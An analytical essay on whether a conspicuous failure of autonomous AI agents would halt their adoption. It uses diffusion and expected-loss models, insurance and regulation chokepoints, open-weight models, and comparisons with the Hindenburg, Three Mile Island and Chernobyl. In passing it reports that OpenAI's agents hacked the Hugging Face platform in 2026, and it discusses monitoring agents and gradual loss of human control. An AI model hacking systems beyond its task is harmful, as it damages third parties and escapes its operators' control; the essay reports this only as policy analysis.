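# Would a visible failure of autonomous AI halt its spread?

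## What halting the spread of autonomous AI would mean

In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, warned that one spectacular failure could do to AI what the burning of the Hindenburg did to passenger airships in 1937. The airship "was a dead technology from that point on", he told The Guardian, and "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, which reports on the interview, gives two of his examples, a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and reports his prediction that such a failure will happen because companies are rushing products to market.

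Wooldridge gave a prize lecture at the Royal Society that same month, and according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that the talk was not a critique of AI. He called systems such as ChatGPT remarkable, though liable to fail in surprising ways. He gives fairly specific reasons for expecting a failure: a promising product, too little testing, and commercial pressure that he calls unbearable. He gives much less support for his further claim that such a failure would kill the technology. As reported, that claim rests only on the comparison with airships.

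Others expect a disaster to bring in rules but leave the technology in use. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, said later in 2026 that AI would have its own "Chernobyl" that year or the next. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN, in *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, says he meant something like an AI attack on electricity generation or a week-long stoppage of the financial sector, and that he thought it might be enough to make world leaders pay attention. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* concludes from the same interview that proper regulation may have to wait for a serious incident. However, UNIAN also says that a large accident could destroy trust in AI and slow it down, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

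AI companies seem to be planning for new rules. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026) quotes an Axios report that executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws Washington would turn to after a first catastrophe. A PJ Media opinion piece argues that nothing beyond a pause is practical.

Wooldridge and Hinton agree that a visible failure is likely, but they differ over what people would do next. "Halting AI" could describe several quite different responses.

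### Who approves the action

Autonomous AI, such as an AI agent, takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent operates autonomously if it reads the complaint, checks the order and sends the money. If it has to wait for a clerk to approve each refund, the clerk makes the decision and the retailer has stopped using the AI autonomously, even though it runs the same software.

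*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases a five-level scale on this separation of skill from autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. If a refund agent pays small claims alone and refers large ones to a clerk, the clerk is an approver. The agent still counts as autonomous AI because it makes most of its payments without anyone reviewing them.

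*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, lists scales that grade autonomy by the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. The user's role is the useful measure for studying what happens after a failure, because an agent returned to a clerk's supervision may score as well on performance tests as it did before.

Requiring human approval also does not always restore human control. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of users who rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. A retailer that reinstates approval by a clerk after a scandal, but expects the clerk to approve four hundred actions an hour, has not reduced the agent's autonomy in practice.

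### Diffusion and the S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the people and organisations that could use it. Plotted over time, the share of them that has adopted a successful technology usually traces an S: slow at first, when few have seen it work, then steep, as each user's example recruits others, then flat, as candidates run out. A simple equation for the yearly change in that share, with a term added for people who leave, is

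change in p = r × p × (1 − p/K) − x × p

Here p is the share now using the technology, K the ceiling it would eventually reach, r the rate at which users bring in new users, and x the rate at which existing users give up. A failure can lower r, lower K or raise x, and use shrinks only when x is larger than r × (1 − p/K). With invented values of r = 1 a year and K = 80%, use shrinks at 20% adoption only if people leave at a rate above 75% a year, while at 70% adoption any rate above 12.5% is enough. A young technology can therefore survive many departures if newcomers keep arriving, and a failure endangers it more by putting newcomers off than by driving existing users away.

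AI agents are at an early stage of adoption in nearly every field except programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to do something such as run code, open a file or send a message. Software engineering made up nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. Use in programming is also growing fast. A later Anthropic analysis estimates that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The sampled tool calls all came from Anthropic's customers, so the proportions could differ for other suppliers. If these proportions are roughly right, a halt would require programmers to stop doing something they already do, while in most other fields it would mean that adoption never took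 place, which is much harder to observe.

### Five things that could happen after a failure

A visible failure of autonomous AI could have five outcomes, each of which would leave different evidence. A retreat means giving up autonomous operation, either by returning the decision to people or by dropping the system. A guardrail is a limit, check or duty that lets autonomous operation continue under tighter conditions. In a supplier switch, users leave the firm whose system failed and buy the same kind of system from another. A temporary pause stops autonomous operation and later allows it again. The fifth outcome is no change.

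| Outcome | Organisations using AI agents | Share of tasks done without approval | Suppliers' market shares | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Falls, or holds if firms keep the software under human approval | Falls and stays down | Little change if all suppliers lose custom together | Bans, compulsory approval of each action, or no new law |
| Guardrails | Holds or goes on rising | Falls in the riskiest tasks, holds in others | May favour firms that can afford to comply | Limits, audits, reporting duties, liability |
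| Supplier switch | Holds | Holds | The failed firm loses and its rivals gain | Perhaps action against that firm |
| Temporary pause | Dips and recovers | Dips and recovers | Depends on who resumes first | A moratorium with an end date or a condition for lifting it |
| No change | Earlier trend continues | Earlier trend continues | Earlier trend continues | None, or none that anyone enforces |

The spread of autonomous AI would halt for good only if many kinds of users retreated from it, and did so across suppliers. Users are more likely to respond in a mix of ways. A hospital might go back to human approval in the same month that a retailer changes vendors and a bank adds a spending limit.

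The difference between a guardrail and a retreat is a matter of degree. If the retailer caps unsupervised refunds at $50 and most claims are for less, the agent still handles most claims on its own. A $1 cap would end that autonomy, whatever the policy is called. Some proposals that sound drastic are guardrails. A compulsory kill switch for advanced AI, which according to PJ Media has support in both American parties, would be compatible with full autonomy, because even the most autonomous agent on the scale of Feng and colleagues has an off-switch. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Such a certificate would be a guardrail if it allowed the agent to run with a human approver, but a retreat if it required a human operator.

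Laws can also restrict the development of AI rather than its use. In September 2026, shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced research until the United States had a new safety regime. As described in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), the plan concerns what laboratories may develop. A retailer whose refund agent already works could keep it running throughout the pause, so autonomous AI could continue to spread even if the bill became law, at least with existing models.

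The share of tasks done without approval is an awkward measure because an influx of new users can lower it even if nobody has become more cautious. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve every action by default, but they can switch the requests off. Anthropic's study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything through in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users may have had a similar effect on the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile), which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic guesses that they shortened because the user base doubled and the holidays ended. If there had been a notorious accident that January, the decline would have looked much like users retreating from autonomous AI.

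Users who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still supervise it. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns and newer ones in about 5%, which suggests that many had moved from checking each step to watching and intervening when needed. Across Anthropic's wider customer traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a looser test than approval of each action. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company cannot see checks that customers make afterwards.

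Confidence and share prices are easier to track than the use of autonomous AI, but they are weaker evidence of a halt. RNZ's summary of Wooldridge's warning mentions damaged trust and stifled interest, which are attitudes. Shoppers may come to distrust the refund agent but keep using it because the shop offers no other way to get their money back. A share price reflects investors' expectations of one company's future profits. It can drop because they expect lawsuits, expensive new checks, or the loss of customers to a competitor. In the last case, the total use of autonomous AI may not change. An insurer could also exclude agents from its policies and cut their use sharply while opinion polls stay flat. Falling confidence may well be an early sign of a halt, but a halt happens only when people stop letting the systems act.

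### Four features that might prevent a reversal

There are four features of AI that might keep a failure from reversing its spread.

A very large number of adopters decide independently whether to use AI agents, so a reversal would need most of them to decide separately to stop. Some could continue whatever the rest did, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a second-hand summary of the Axios report, lists models that nobody can withdraw among the obstacles to a shutdown. However, there may be a chokepoint, an actor such as a model developer, insurer or regulator whose single decision can stop many adopters at once. For example, a thousand retailers that rent the same model all depend on its supplier.

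Firms that adopt autonomous AI also stand to gain a considerable advantage over competitors. A firm that puts its clerks back in charge while its rivals do not will bear the extra cost alone, so each firm has a reason to keep using AI even if all of them would prefer to stop together. PJ Media extends the argument to countries, with China as the rival, and adds that investors have put more than a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure. That investment gives suppliers a strong motive to keep selling, but it gives a retailer that has just lost money to a faulty agent no reason to keep using one.

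Some work may have few substitutes for an autonomous system, so giving up the autonomy would mean giving up the work. A clerk can replace the refund agent, as long as the retailer still employs one. A substitute is less obvious for long, complicated jobs. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Cybersecurity could be a stronger case still. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the Axios report, many specialists believe that only defensive AI can counter rogue AI, though Freedom Bunker also notes that this belief is convenient for the companies selling defensive AI.

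Finally, customers may blame a failure on one company's carelessness and switch to a competitor, in which case overall use of autonomous AI does not fall. Blaming one company no longer protects the others if there is spillover, which happens when people apply their judgement of one failed system to other systems of the same kind. Spillover seems more likely where several suppliers' products fail in the same way, or where the public does not distinguish between them.

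### What the evidence can show

Nobody has seen a whole economy respond to an AI catastrophe, so all of the evidence is indirect. Models of an adopter's decision can show the costs and probabilities at which abandoning the technology becomes sensible, but not what those costs and probabilities actually are. The outcomes of historical disasters are known, but there are few cases, and people tend to remember the accidents that ended a technology and forget the ones that didn't. Self-driving cars are the closest comparison because they are autonomous AI that has already crashed in public, but they are easier to stop than software because a few operators run them on roads that governments control.

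Experiments can show whether one system's failure makes people think worse of others, which history cannot show cleanly. But participants usually judge a story, and they lose nothing by rejecting AI. The agent incidents of 2026 are better evidence in this respect because developers and customers had real money at stake. However, the record covers months at most, and the harm fell well short of a catastrophe. Surveys cover many more organisations but rely on what respondents say they did or intend to do. Government responses are on the public record, but a law passed after an accident may have been coming anyway, and its text does not show how many people kept using the technology once it was in force.

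## Models of the decision to keep, restrict or abandon autonomy after a failure

A retailer that reads about another company's disastrous AI agent has to decide what to do with its own. Call the yearly benefit of letting its refund agent act alone B. This is the gain over the best alternative, which here is a team of clerks. Call the chance of a serious failure in any year p, and the cost of that failure to the retailer L. A retailer that cares only about its average result should keep the agent autonomous as long as

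B > p × L

If B is $2m and L is $20m, autonomy pays as long as p is below 10%, because a 10% chance of losing $20m costs $2m a year on average. All figures in the retailer's example are illustrative.

The retailer has to estimate p. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to express the estimate because it works like a tally of years with and without a failure. Beta(1, 49) represents the belief of someone who has in effect seen one year with a failure and 49 without. Its mean is 1/50, or 2%, so the retailer expects to lose $0.4m a year to failures and make a net gain of $1.6m.

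Now an agent fails spectacularly at another company. If the retailer counts this as one more bad year, its belief becomes Beta(2, 49), with a mean of 2/51, or about 3.9%. The estimated risk has nearly doubled, but autonomy is still worth about $1.2m a year. The retailer would need to see five such failures, with no quiet years in between, for its estimate to pass 10%.

This result depends on how much evidence the original 2% was based on. Beta(0.1, 4.9) has the same mean but a tenth of the evidence, and a single failure raises it to 1.1/6, or 18%, well above the level at which autonomy is no longer worthwhile. One accident should therefore alarm adopters more when a technology is new. Under the original prior, if the retailer also learned that 99 other companies had run similar agents that year without trouble, its estimate would drop to 2/150, or 1.3%, despite the failure. But companies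 rarely announce that nothing went wrong, so adopters may well overestimate the risk after a famous accident.

### Adding a guardrail

The retailer can also keep the agent and restrict it. Suppose a cap on unsupervised refunds, together with a monitor that freezes unusual payments, costs $0.3m a year and removes three quarters of the risk. The yearly value of each option, in millions of dollars, is then

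- autonomy without the guardrail: 2 − 20p
- autonomy with the guardrail: 1.7 − 5p
- retreat to clerks: 0

At the original estimate of 2%, the agent is worth $1.6m with or without the guardrail. At 3.9%, it is worth about $1.5m with the guardrail and $1.2m without, so the guardrail pays for itself. The guardrail also makes retreat much less likely, because the guarded agent remains worth having until p reaches 34%, and the retailer's estimate would get that high only after 25 failures in a row.

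More generally, a guardrail that costs c and removes a share g of the risk moves the point of retreat from B/L to (B − c)/((1 − g) × L). The retailer will tolerate more risk with the guardrail as long as c is less than g × B, which here is $1.5m. Even a fairly expensive guardrail can therefore keep a company from giving up autonomy, if it removes enough of the risk. If this one removed only a quarter of the risk, the point of retreat would be 11%, barely above the 10% without it.

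Good guardrails may not stay cheap. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. More and more work then becomes cheap to hand to an agent but too expensive to check. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may share the agent's blind spots. In the retailer's terms, human checking raises c, and AI checking may lower g. However, the gap between the two costs widens because of their assumptions, and some guardrails need very little checking. For example, a daily limit on total payouts costs little more to enforce on a million claims than on a thousand.

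### When competitors keep their agents

So far, the model has assumed that a retailer that gives up its agent loses only the agent's benefit. If its rivals keep theirs, it may also lose customers to shops that charge less or pay refunds faster. Suppose this costs it another $1m a year. The retailer will now keep an unguarded agent until p reaches 15% and a guarded one until p reaches 54%. With p near 54%, it would be running a guarded agent that it would expect to fail every other year if unguarded.

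In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of pressure to grow. They argue that as AI gets better at investment, supply chains and other business decisions, companies that keep strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and people who resist handing over control will lose their positions to people who don't.

Their argument applies to guardrails as well as to retreat. If the true risk is 3.9% a year, about 82% of unguarded agents will get through five years without a failure, and their owners will each have saved the $1.5m that a competitor spent on the guardrail. The guardrail is still the better choice on average, but an investor comparing the companies after five years would usually find the ones without guardrails ahead.

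*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about job cuts. In its model, each firm gains by automating no matter what the others do, but the workers it lays off then buy less from all of them. No voluntary agreement to limit automation can last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. The problem is worst in fragmented industries, where each firm presumably bears only a small part of the harm it causes. The harm in the model is lost demand, not accidents, and the firms are identical and choose only once, so the model cannot show how they would learn from a failure. If the same logic applies to accidents, it is harder for adopters to cut back on autonomy together when there are many of them acting independently.

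The retailers face the same problem when p is between 34% and 54%. They would all do better if they gave up their agents together, since none would then lose customers to the others, but none wants to go first. The outcome depends on how much business a retailer would win by keeping its agents after the others had given theirs up. If it would win $1m, it does better to keep them whatever the others do, and only an enforceable rule can get every retailer to give them up. If it would win nothing, each retailer will give up its agents once it expects the others to, and abandonment could spread like a bank run.

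Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the bank run to illustrate how expectations can fulfil themselves. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces AI's spread and neglect how people organise against a technology. He cites the Writers Guild of America, which demanded protective rules on AI in 2023, and argues that AI's path may branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider coordinated resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion against it. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

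*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises what seems to be the more important question of how strong the pressure to compete is when people also have selfish reasons not to lose control. In the retailer's case, the $1m represents this pressure, and even its direction is uncertain, because some customers might prefer a shop with human clerks after a frightening accident. If retreat brought in $0.5m of new business, the retailer would give up an unguarded agent at 7.5% and a guarded one at 24%. Competition can therefore encourage retreat, at least where customers can tell which companies use agents and care.

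### What would make retreat the better choice

In the basic example, the retailer responds to one failure elsewhere by adding a guardrail. Fairly modest changes to the example can lead to a different response. The table leaves out customers gained from or lost to competitors.

| Change to the example | Estimate of p after the failure | Unguarded agent pays up to | Guarded agent pays up to | Best response |
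|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 10% | 34% | Add the guardrail |
| The retailer may share the flaw | 27% | 10% | 34% | Add the guardrail if it stops the flaw, otherwise pause or retreat |
| Liability raises L to $200m | 3.9% | 1% | 3.4% | Retreat |
| No workable guardrail | 3.9% | 10% | – | Keep the agent as it is |
| A good substitute cuts B to $0.45m | 3.9% | 2.3% | 3% | Retreat |

The 27% estimate assumes that the retailer rents the same model as the company whose agent failed. The retailer thinks there is an even chance that its own agent has the same flaw, and it expects a flawed agent to fail every other year. If no guardrail stops the flaw, the retailer might pause the agent while the supplier looks for a fix. A month's pause costs about $170,000 in lost benefit and avoids about $450,000 in expected losses. A shared model can therefore cause many companies to stop at the same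 time, but it also lets them restart together when the supplier fixes the flaw. Spillover could also lead companies with unrelated systems to stop.

With L at $200m, a guarded agent is worth $0.7m a year before the failure and loses money after it. One accident at another company is then enough to make the retailer abandon autonomy, unless rivals keep theirs and retreat costs the extra $1m, in which case the retailer continues up to 5.4%. Liability is also limited because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the retailer had only $30m in assets, the threat of a $200m judgment would influence it no more than that of a $30m one.

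Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether AI developers have this problem, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt many of the startups, but that the largest technology companies could pay. Those estimates date quickly. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, while Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put it above $65 billion. Trout also doubts that being judgment-proof is the main reason developers take too little care, and gives more weight to the race for market share.

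The lack of a guardrail causes a retreat when the safety record is also thin, but not by itself. The retailer with a tenth of the evidence, whose estimate jumped to 18%, would keep a guarded agent but give up an unguarded one. The kind of sudden abandonment Wooldridge fears is most plausible in these conditions, when the technology is new and nobody knows how to make it safer.

A good substitute makes B small, so retreat loses little. But the substitute may get worse the longer the agent runs. A retailer that has dismissed its clerks must hire and train new ones before it can go back. Catalini and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which companies automate junior jobs and so stop training people who could later have the experience to check the agents. Retreat would be easiest in the first years of adoption, when there is also the least evidence about safety.

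### Harm to people outside the company

L includes only the retailer's own losses from a failure. Suppose a failure also does $80m of damage to people who have no dealings with the shop, and the retailer never has to pay for it. Counting all the harm, an unguarded agent stops being worthwhile when p reaches 2%, and a guarded one when p reaches 6.8%. The retailer would keep using them until p reached 10% and 34% respectively. It would also add the guardrail too late, because the guardrail is worth paying for once p passes 0.4% if all the harm is counted, but the retailer gains from it only once p passes 2%.

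Competition widens the gap between the retailer's threshold for dropping the agent and society's. A retreating retailer loses $1m to its rivals, which gives it a good reason to keep the agent, but society loses little because most of that money goes to other shops. The retailer will therefore keep a guarded agent up to 54%, even though society would want it gone at 6.8%.

Outsiders can also benefit from an agent, for example through lower prices, and these benefits would raise the social limits. Private retreat is too rare only where outsiders' share of the harm exceeds their share of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be common. They describe companies that keep the gains from unverified agents and leave the wider risk to everyone else, and they propose liability rules that would make the companies pay for rare, severe harm.

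Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt third parties helps to show where companies are likely to retreat from autonomy. Customers who lose money can take their business elsewhere, so the market already pushes companies, imperfectly, to be careful, but third parties can't apply this pressure because they aren't customers. A retailer whose agent keeps refusing valid refunds will probably restrict it without any prompting. The retailer has much less reason to act if the agent handles refunds well but occasionally damages another company's computers. Trout thinks the incentive is weakest for rare catastrophes, because a company gains little competitive advantage from preventing something its customers have never seen happen.

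### How quickly adoption could recover

The diffusion equation given earlier can show, in simplified form, how adoption as a whole would change over time, which a model of one company's choice does not. Let a be the share of companies using autonomous agents. If the ceiling is 100% and no company gives the technology up, the log-odds of adoption, ln(a/(1 − a)), rise by a fixed amount every year. If that amount is 1, adoption would go from 50% (log-odds of 0) to 73% (log-odds of 1) in a year.

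Suppose a failure makes the log-odds fall at a rate of 1 a year for six months. Adoption drops from 50% to about 38%. If growth then resumes at its old rate, adoption takes another six months to get back to 50%. Without the failure, it would have reached 73% by then. The curve stays a year behind but still reaches the same ceiling.

The same six-month decline would be much harder to notice in a field where few companies use agents. Adoption would fall from 5% to 3.1%, which an ordinary survey might miss. The decline would have to last longer to come close to halting the spread of agents. Three years at the same rate would reduce adoption from 50% to under 5%.

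How long the decline lasts depends partly on what adopters learn after the failure. The retailer's risk estimate of 3.9% would return to 2% after 49 more years without a serious failure. A thousand companies that shared their records could collect 49 years of experience in under three weeks, though probably not without a failure. If the true risk is 2%, a thousand agents would produce about 20 serious failures a year. Companies would hear of a new one in the news every few weeks, and only those that saw the complete record would learn that the risk had not changed.

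### Who can stop many adopters at once

Both models treat adopters as if they decided independently. If each of a thousand retailers has a 10% chance of giving up its agent after an accident, about a hundred will do so, and the chance that half of the thousand will is practically zero. But if 400 of them rent their model from one developer, and that developer has a 10% chance of suspending it, there is a 10% chance that all 400 stop on the same day.

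Few companies develop frontier models. A developer that suspends a model loses the income from every customer who uses it, but a flaw in the model could also cause losses for all those customers at once. Developers paused some work on their own models after the agent incidents of 2026, although pausing training leaves customers' existing agents running.

Developers also share a reputation. Trout points out that one careless developer could damage the whole industry, and that each has an incentive to cut corners because most of the damage would fall on its competitors. Trout thinks that in the extreme case the industry could collapse and consumers could lose the benefits of AI for a generation. That would require one developer's failure to do serious harm to the reputations of the rest.

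An insurer can stop adopters by refusing to cover them, but it is more likely to impose guardrails. Suppose an insurer covers the retailer's $20m loss and charges the expected cost plus 25%. After the accident elsewhere, the premium for an unguarded agent rises from $0.5m to about $1m, while a guarded agent would cost only about $0.25m to insure. This gives the retailer a good reason to install the guardrail even if its managers would otherwise have ignored the accident. Trout lists several other tools, including deductibles, monitoring, and cover that depends on meeting safety standards, all of which can leave the agent running.

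A refusal to insure makes a retailer retreat from autonomy only if it cannot operate without insurance, perhaps because a law, a lender or a large customer requires it. The market is also immature. Trout found that several startups and the large insurers Chubb and Munich Re sell AI policies, but only for small and medium-sized harm to customers. Trout wants governments to make leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers. Because cover would be compulsory, that insurer could stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it. The American nuclear industry has a related arrangement, in which power companies must belong to an inspection body before they can buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the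 company did not fund the research.

Governments could restrict AI more widely than any insurer could, but probably not quickly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an international halt to frontier AI and mainly recommend that governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to carry one out. They discuss controls on specialised chips at length, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Running a refund agent takes far fewer, so chip controls would slow the development of new models much more than they would limit the use of existing agents.

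National borders also limit what any one regulator can do. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's strict AI law and China's binding rules with the largely voluntary American approach, and expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. After an accident, one country might restrict or ban autonomous agents while they continued to spread in another.

### How far open-weight models weaken the chokepoints

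A developer's decision to withdraw a model has less effect if customers can switch to an open-weight one. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That is slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal.

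The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Part of the difference may come from how the open models are hosted, because people running private tests often use outside companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

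Test scores are also an imperfect guide to whether a company could switch. Standard evaluations run coding models in a very simple set-up, without the tools that developers trained them to use, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI. Based on practical work, Cloutier and colleagues judge that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models.

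Most adopters could probably tolerate a lag of four or even eight months. If switching to an open-weight model reduced the retailer's benefit from $2m to $1.5m, it would still keep an unguarded agent at an estimated risk of failure of up to 7.5%, and a guarded one at up to 24%. At an estimate of 3.9%, it would change suppliers rather than go back to clerks. A company that uses agents to defend its computers has more to lose from switching, because open-weight models lag further behind in cyber capabilities and its attackers may be using the newest models.

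A developer can repair a hosted model for all its customers at once, but a company running its own copy of an open-weight model has to install the repair itself. Some developers also promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, and a company that downloads a model may lose that protection. These risks would make guardrails more valuable to the companies that switched.

Open-weight models weaken insurers and regulators much less. An insurer can exclude all autonomous agents from a policy, and a government can require a clerk to approve every refund, whichever model the retailer uses. Some small users would evade such rules, but a large retailer with auditors and a public address would find that difficult. The supply of new open-weight models is also fairly concentrated. Many of the strongest in Epoch AI's May data came from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai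 and DeepSeek. If those companies stopped publishing new models, existing copies would keep working but would fall steadily further behind. Barnett and Scher expect developers to keep releasing highly capable models openly unless governments intervene. While those releases continue, a shutdown aimed only at closed developers would leave most companies with a usable agent, so a lasting halt would need rules that also bind the companies running the agents.

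## Historical technologies after conspicuous disasters

Passenger airships disappeared after the Hindenburg fire, and several countries gave up on nuclear power after a reactor accident. Steam boilers, automated share trading and the Boeing 737 MAX also had disasters, but people went on using them under new rules. The number of deaths does not explain the difference. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet the United States did not start building another reactor for about thirty years. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and airlines were carrying passengers on it again less than two years after the second crash. Better explanations are how many adopters each technology had, how much they gained by continuing, what substitutes were available, and who or what was blamed, though some of these technologies were already in economic trouble before their disasters.

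### The Hindenburg and the missing helium

The Hindenburg caught fire on May 6, 1937, as it came in to land at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and burned in less than 40 seconds. Smithsonian Magazine reports 36 deaths, including 35 of the 97 people aboard. The US Department of Commerce investigated but could not establish what had lit the fire. The fuel was hydrogen, which the Germans had used to fill the ship because the United States controlled the supply of helium, which doesn't burn.

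Time magazine wrote that the Hindenburg accident would probably end the use of hydrogen in passenger airships, and Hugo Eckener, who ran the Zeppelin company, vowed never to use it in one again. He went to Washington to ask for helium for his next ship, and President Roosevelt promised it for peaceful purposes.

Then Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. According to *HELIUM SUPPLIES*, a Press Association news report from that May, the sale needed the unanimous approval of a board of cabinet members, and Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, blocked it on the grounds that the gas had military importance. The five other members disagreed, but Roosevelt believed the law gave him no power to overrule even one objector. Eckener called the decision a death sentence for commercial airships. His next ship flew with hydrogen and never carried paying passengers.

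The airship therefore had an obvious guardrail, and a chokepoint kept the company from installing it. Ickes was worried about war, not about passengers.

Helium might not have saved the airship for long. By Time's count, storms and accidents had destroyed 25 of the Hindenburg's 128 German predecessors, and only two of the 128 were left, one of them decommissioned. The US Navy had also lost two giant helium airships in accidents. In May 1939 a Boeing flying boat crossed the Atlantic in about half the time an airship took, and at a much lower cost to the airline. The Hindenburg fire ended a business with one operator and hardly any airships, about two years before a better substitute would have taken its customers. Wooldridge's comparison is weak because AI agents have many users and no better substitute is in sight.

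### Three Mile Island and an industry already in trouble

On March 28, 1979, a water pump stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and the control panel didn't show the operators that cooling water was escaping through it. About half of the reactor's core melted, but very little radiation got out. People within 16 kilometres received a dose of about 0.08 millisieverts, compared with the 2 or so that Europeans receive from natural sources every year (Csereklyei, 2013, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*). Even so, American utilities later cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders.

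The 1979 Three Mile Island accident cannot explain all the cancellations of American reactors, because 40% of those between 1960 and 2010 came before it (Hultman and Koomey 2013, *Three Mile Island*). *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Hultman, adds that utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

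The industry had other problems. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but the oil shocks cut that to around 3%. Utilities normally aimed for 15–20% spare capacity, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41%. Interest rates peaked at about 20% just after the accident, which made it very expensive to borrow for plants that took many years to build. Some companies had also started construction with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

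In the diffusion equation, the rate at which new users joined had fallen almost to zero before the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident could still have led to the cancellation of half-built plants or prevented a later revival. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took much longer to build than earlier ones, possibly because the rules took effect during their construction. It is harder to say whether orders would have revived in the 1980s without the accident. Koomey and Hultman think the other problems mattered more in total, but this can't be determined from the dates of the cancellations, since 60% came after the accident.

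Csereklyei, by contrast, tested interest rates and inflation alongside the accidents and found that neither had a significant effect on American construction, while Three Mile Island had a very large one. But the accident variable in her American model covers every year from 1979 to 2009, so it also captures the effects of anything else that depressed construction throughout those years, including the excess capacity and a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition.

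### Two estimates of the Chernobyl effect

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, was far worse. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) puts the deaths at about 30 within three months and cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 additional deaths from cancer. Many countries were still building reactors at the time, so there was more construction for an accident to stop.

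Csereklyei estimated its effect with yearly data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The model is roughly

ln(S + 1) = a + b × ln(S′ + 1) + c × ln(E′) + accident variables

Here S is the capacity, in megawatts, of the reactors that a country began building that year, S′ is the same figure for the year before, E′ is the country's energy consumption the year before, and a is a constant that differs between countries. Each accident variable switches on in the year of the accident and stays on for a period that also differs between countries. To find those periods, Csereklyei ran 30,504 regressions per country, one for every combination of durations, and kept the best fit.

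The coefficient for Three Mile Island was −0.02, which is effectively no worldwide effect. For Chernobyl it was −0.82. A drop of 0.82 in a natural logarithm is a fall of 56%, so countries would have started 127% more nuclear capacity without the accident, rather than the 82% more that Csereklyei infers.

Both percentages are too precise, because in at least half of the country-years in the data nobody began a reactor. The coefficient therefore depends much more on whether a country built anything than on how much it built. A drop of 12 percentage points in each country's annual chance of starting a 1,000-megawatt reactor would produce about the same coefficient. That is one fewer reactor per country roughly every eight years.

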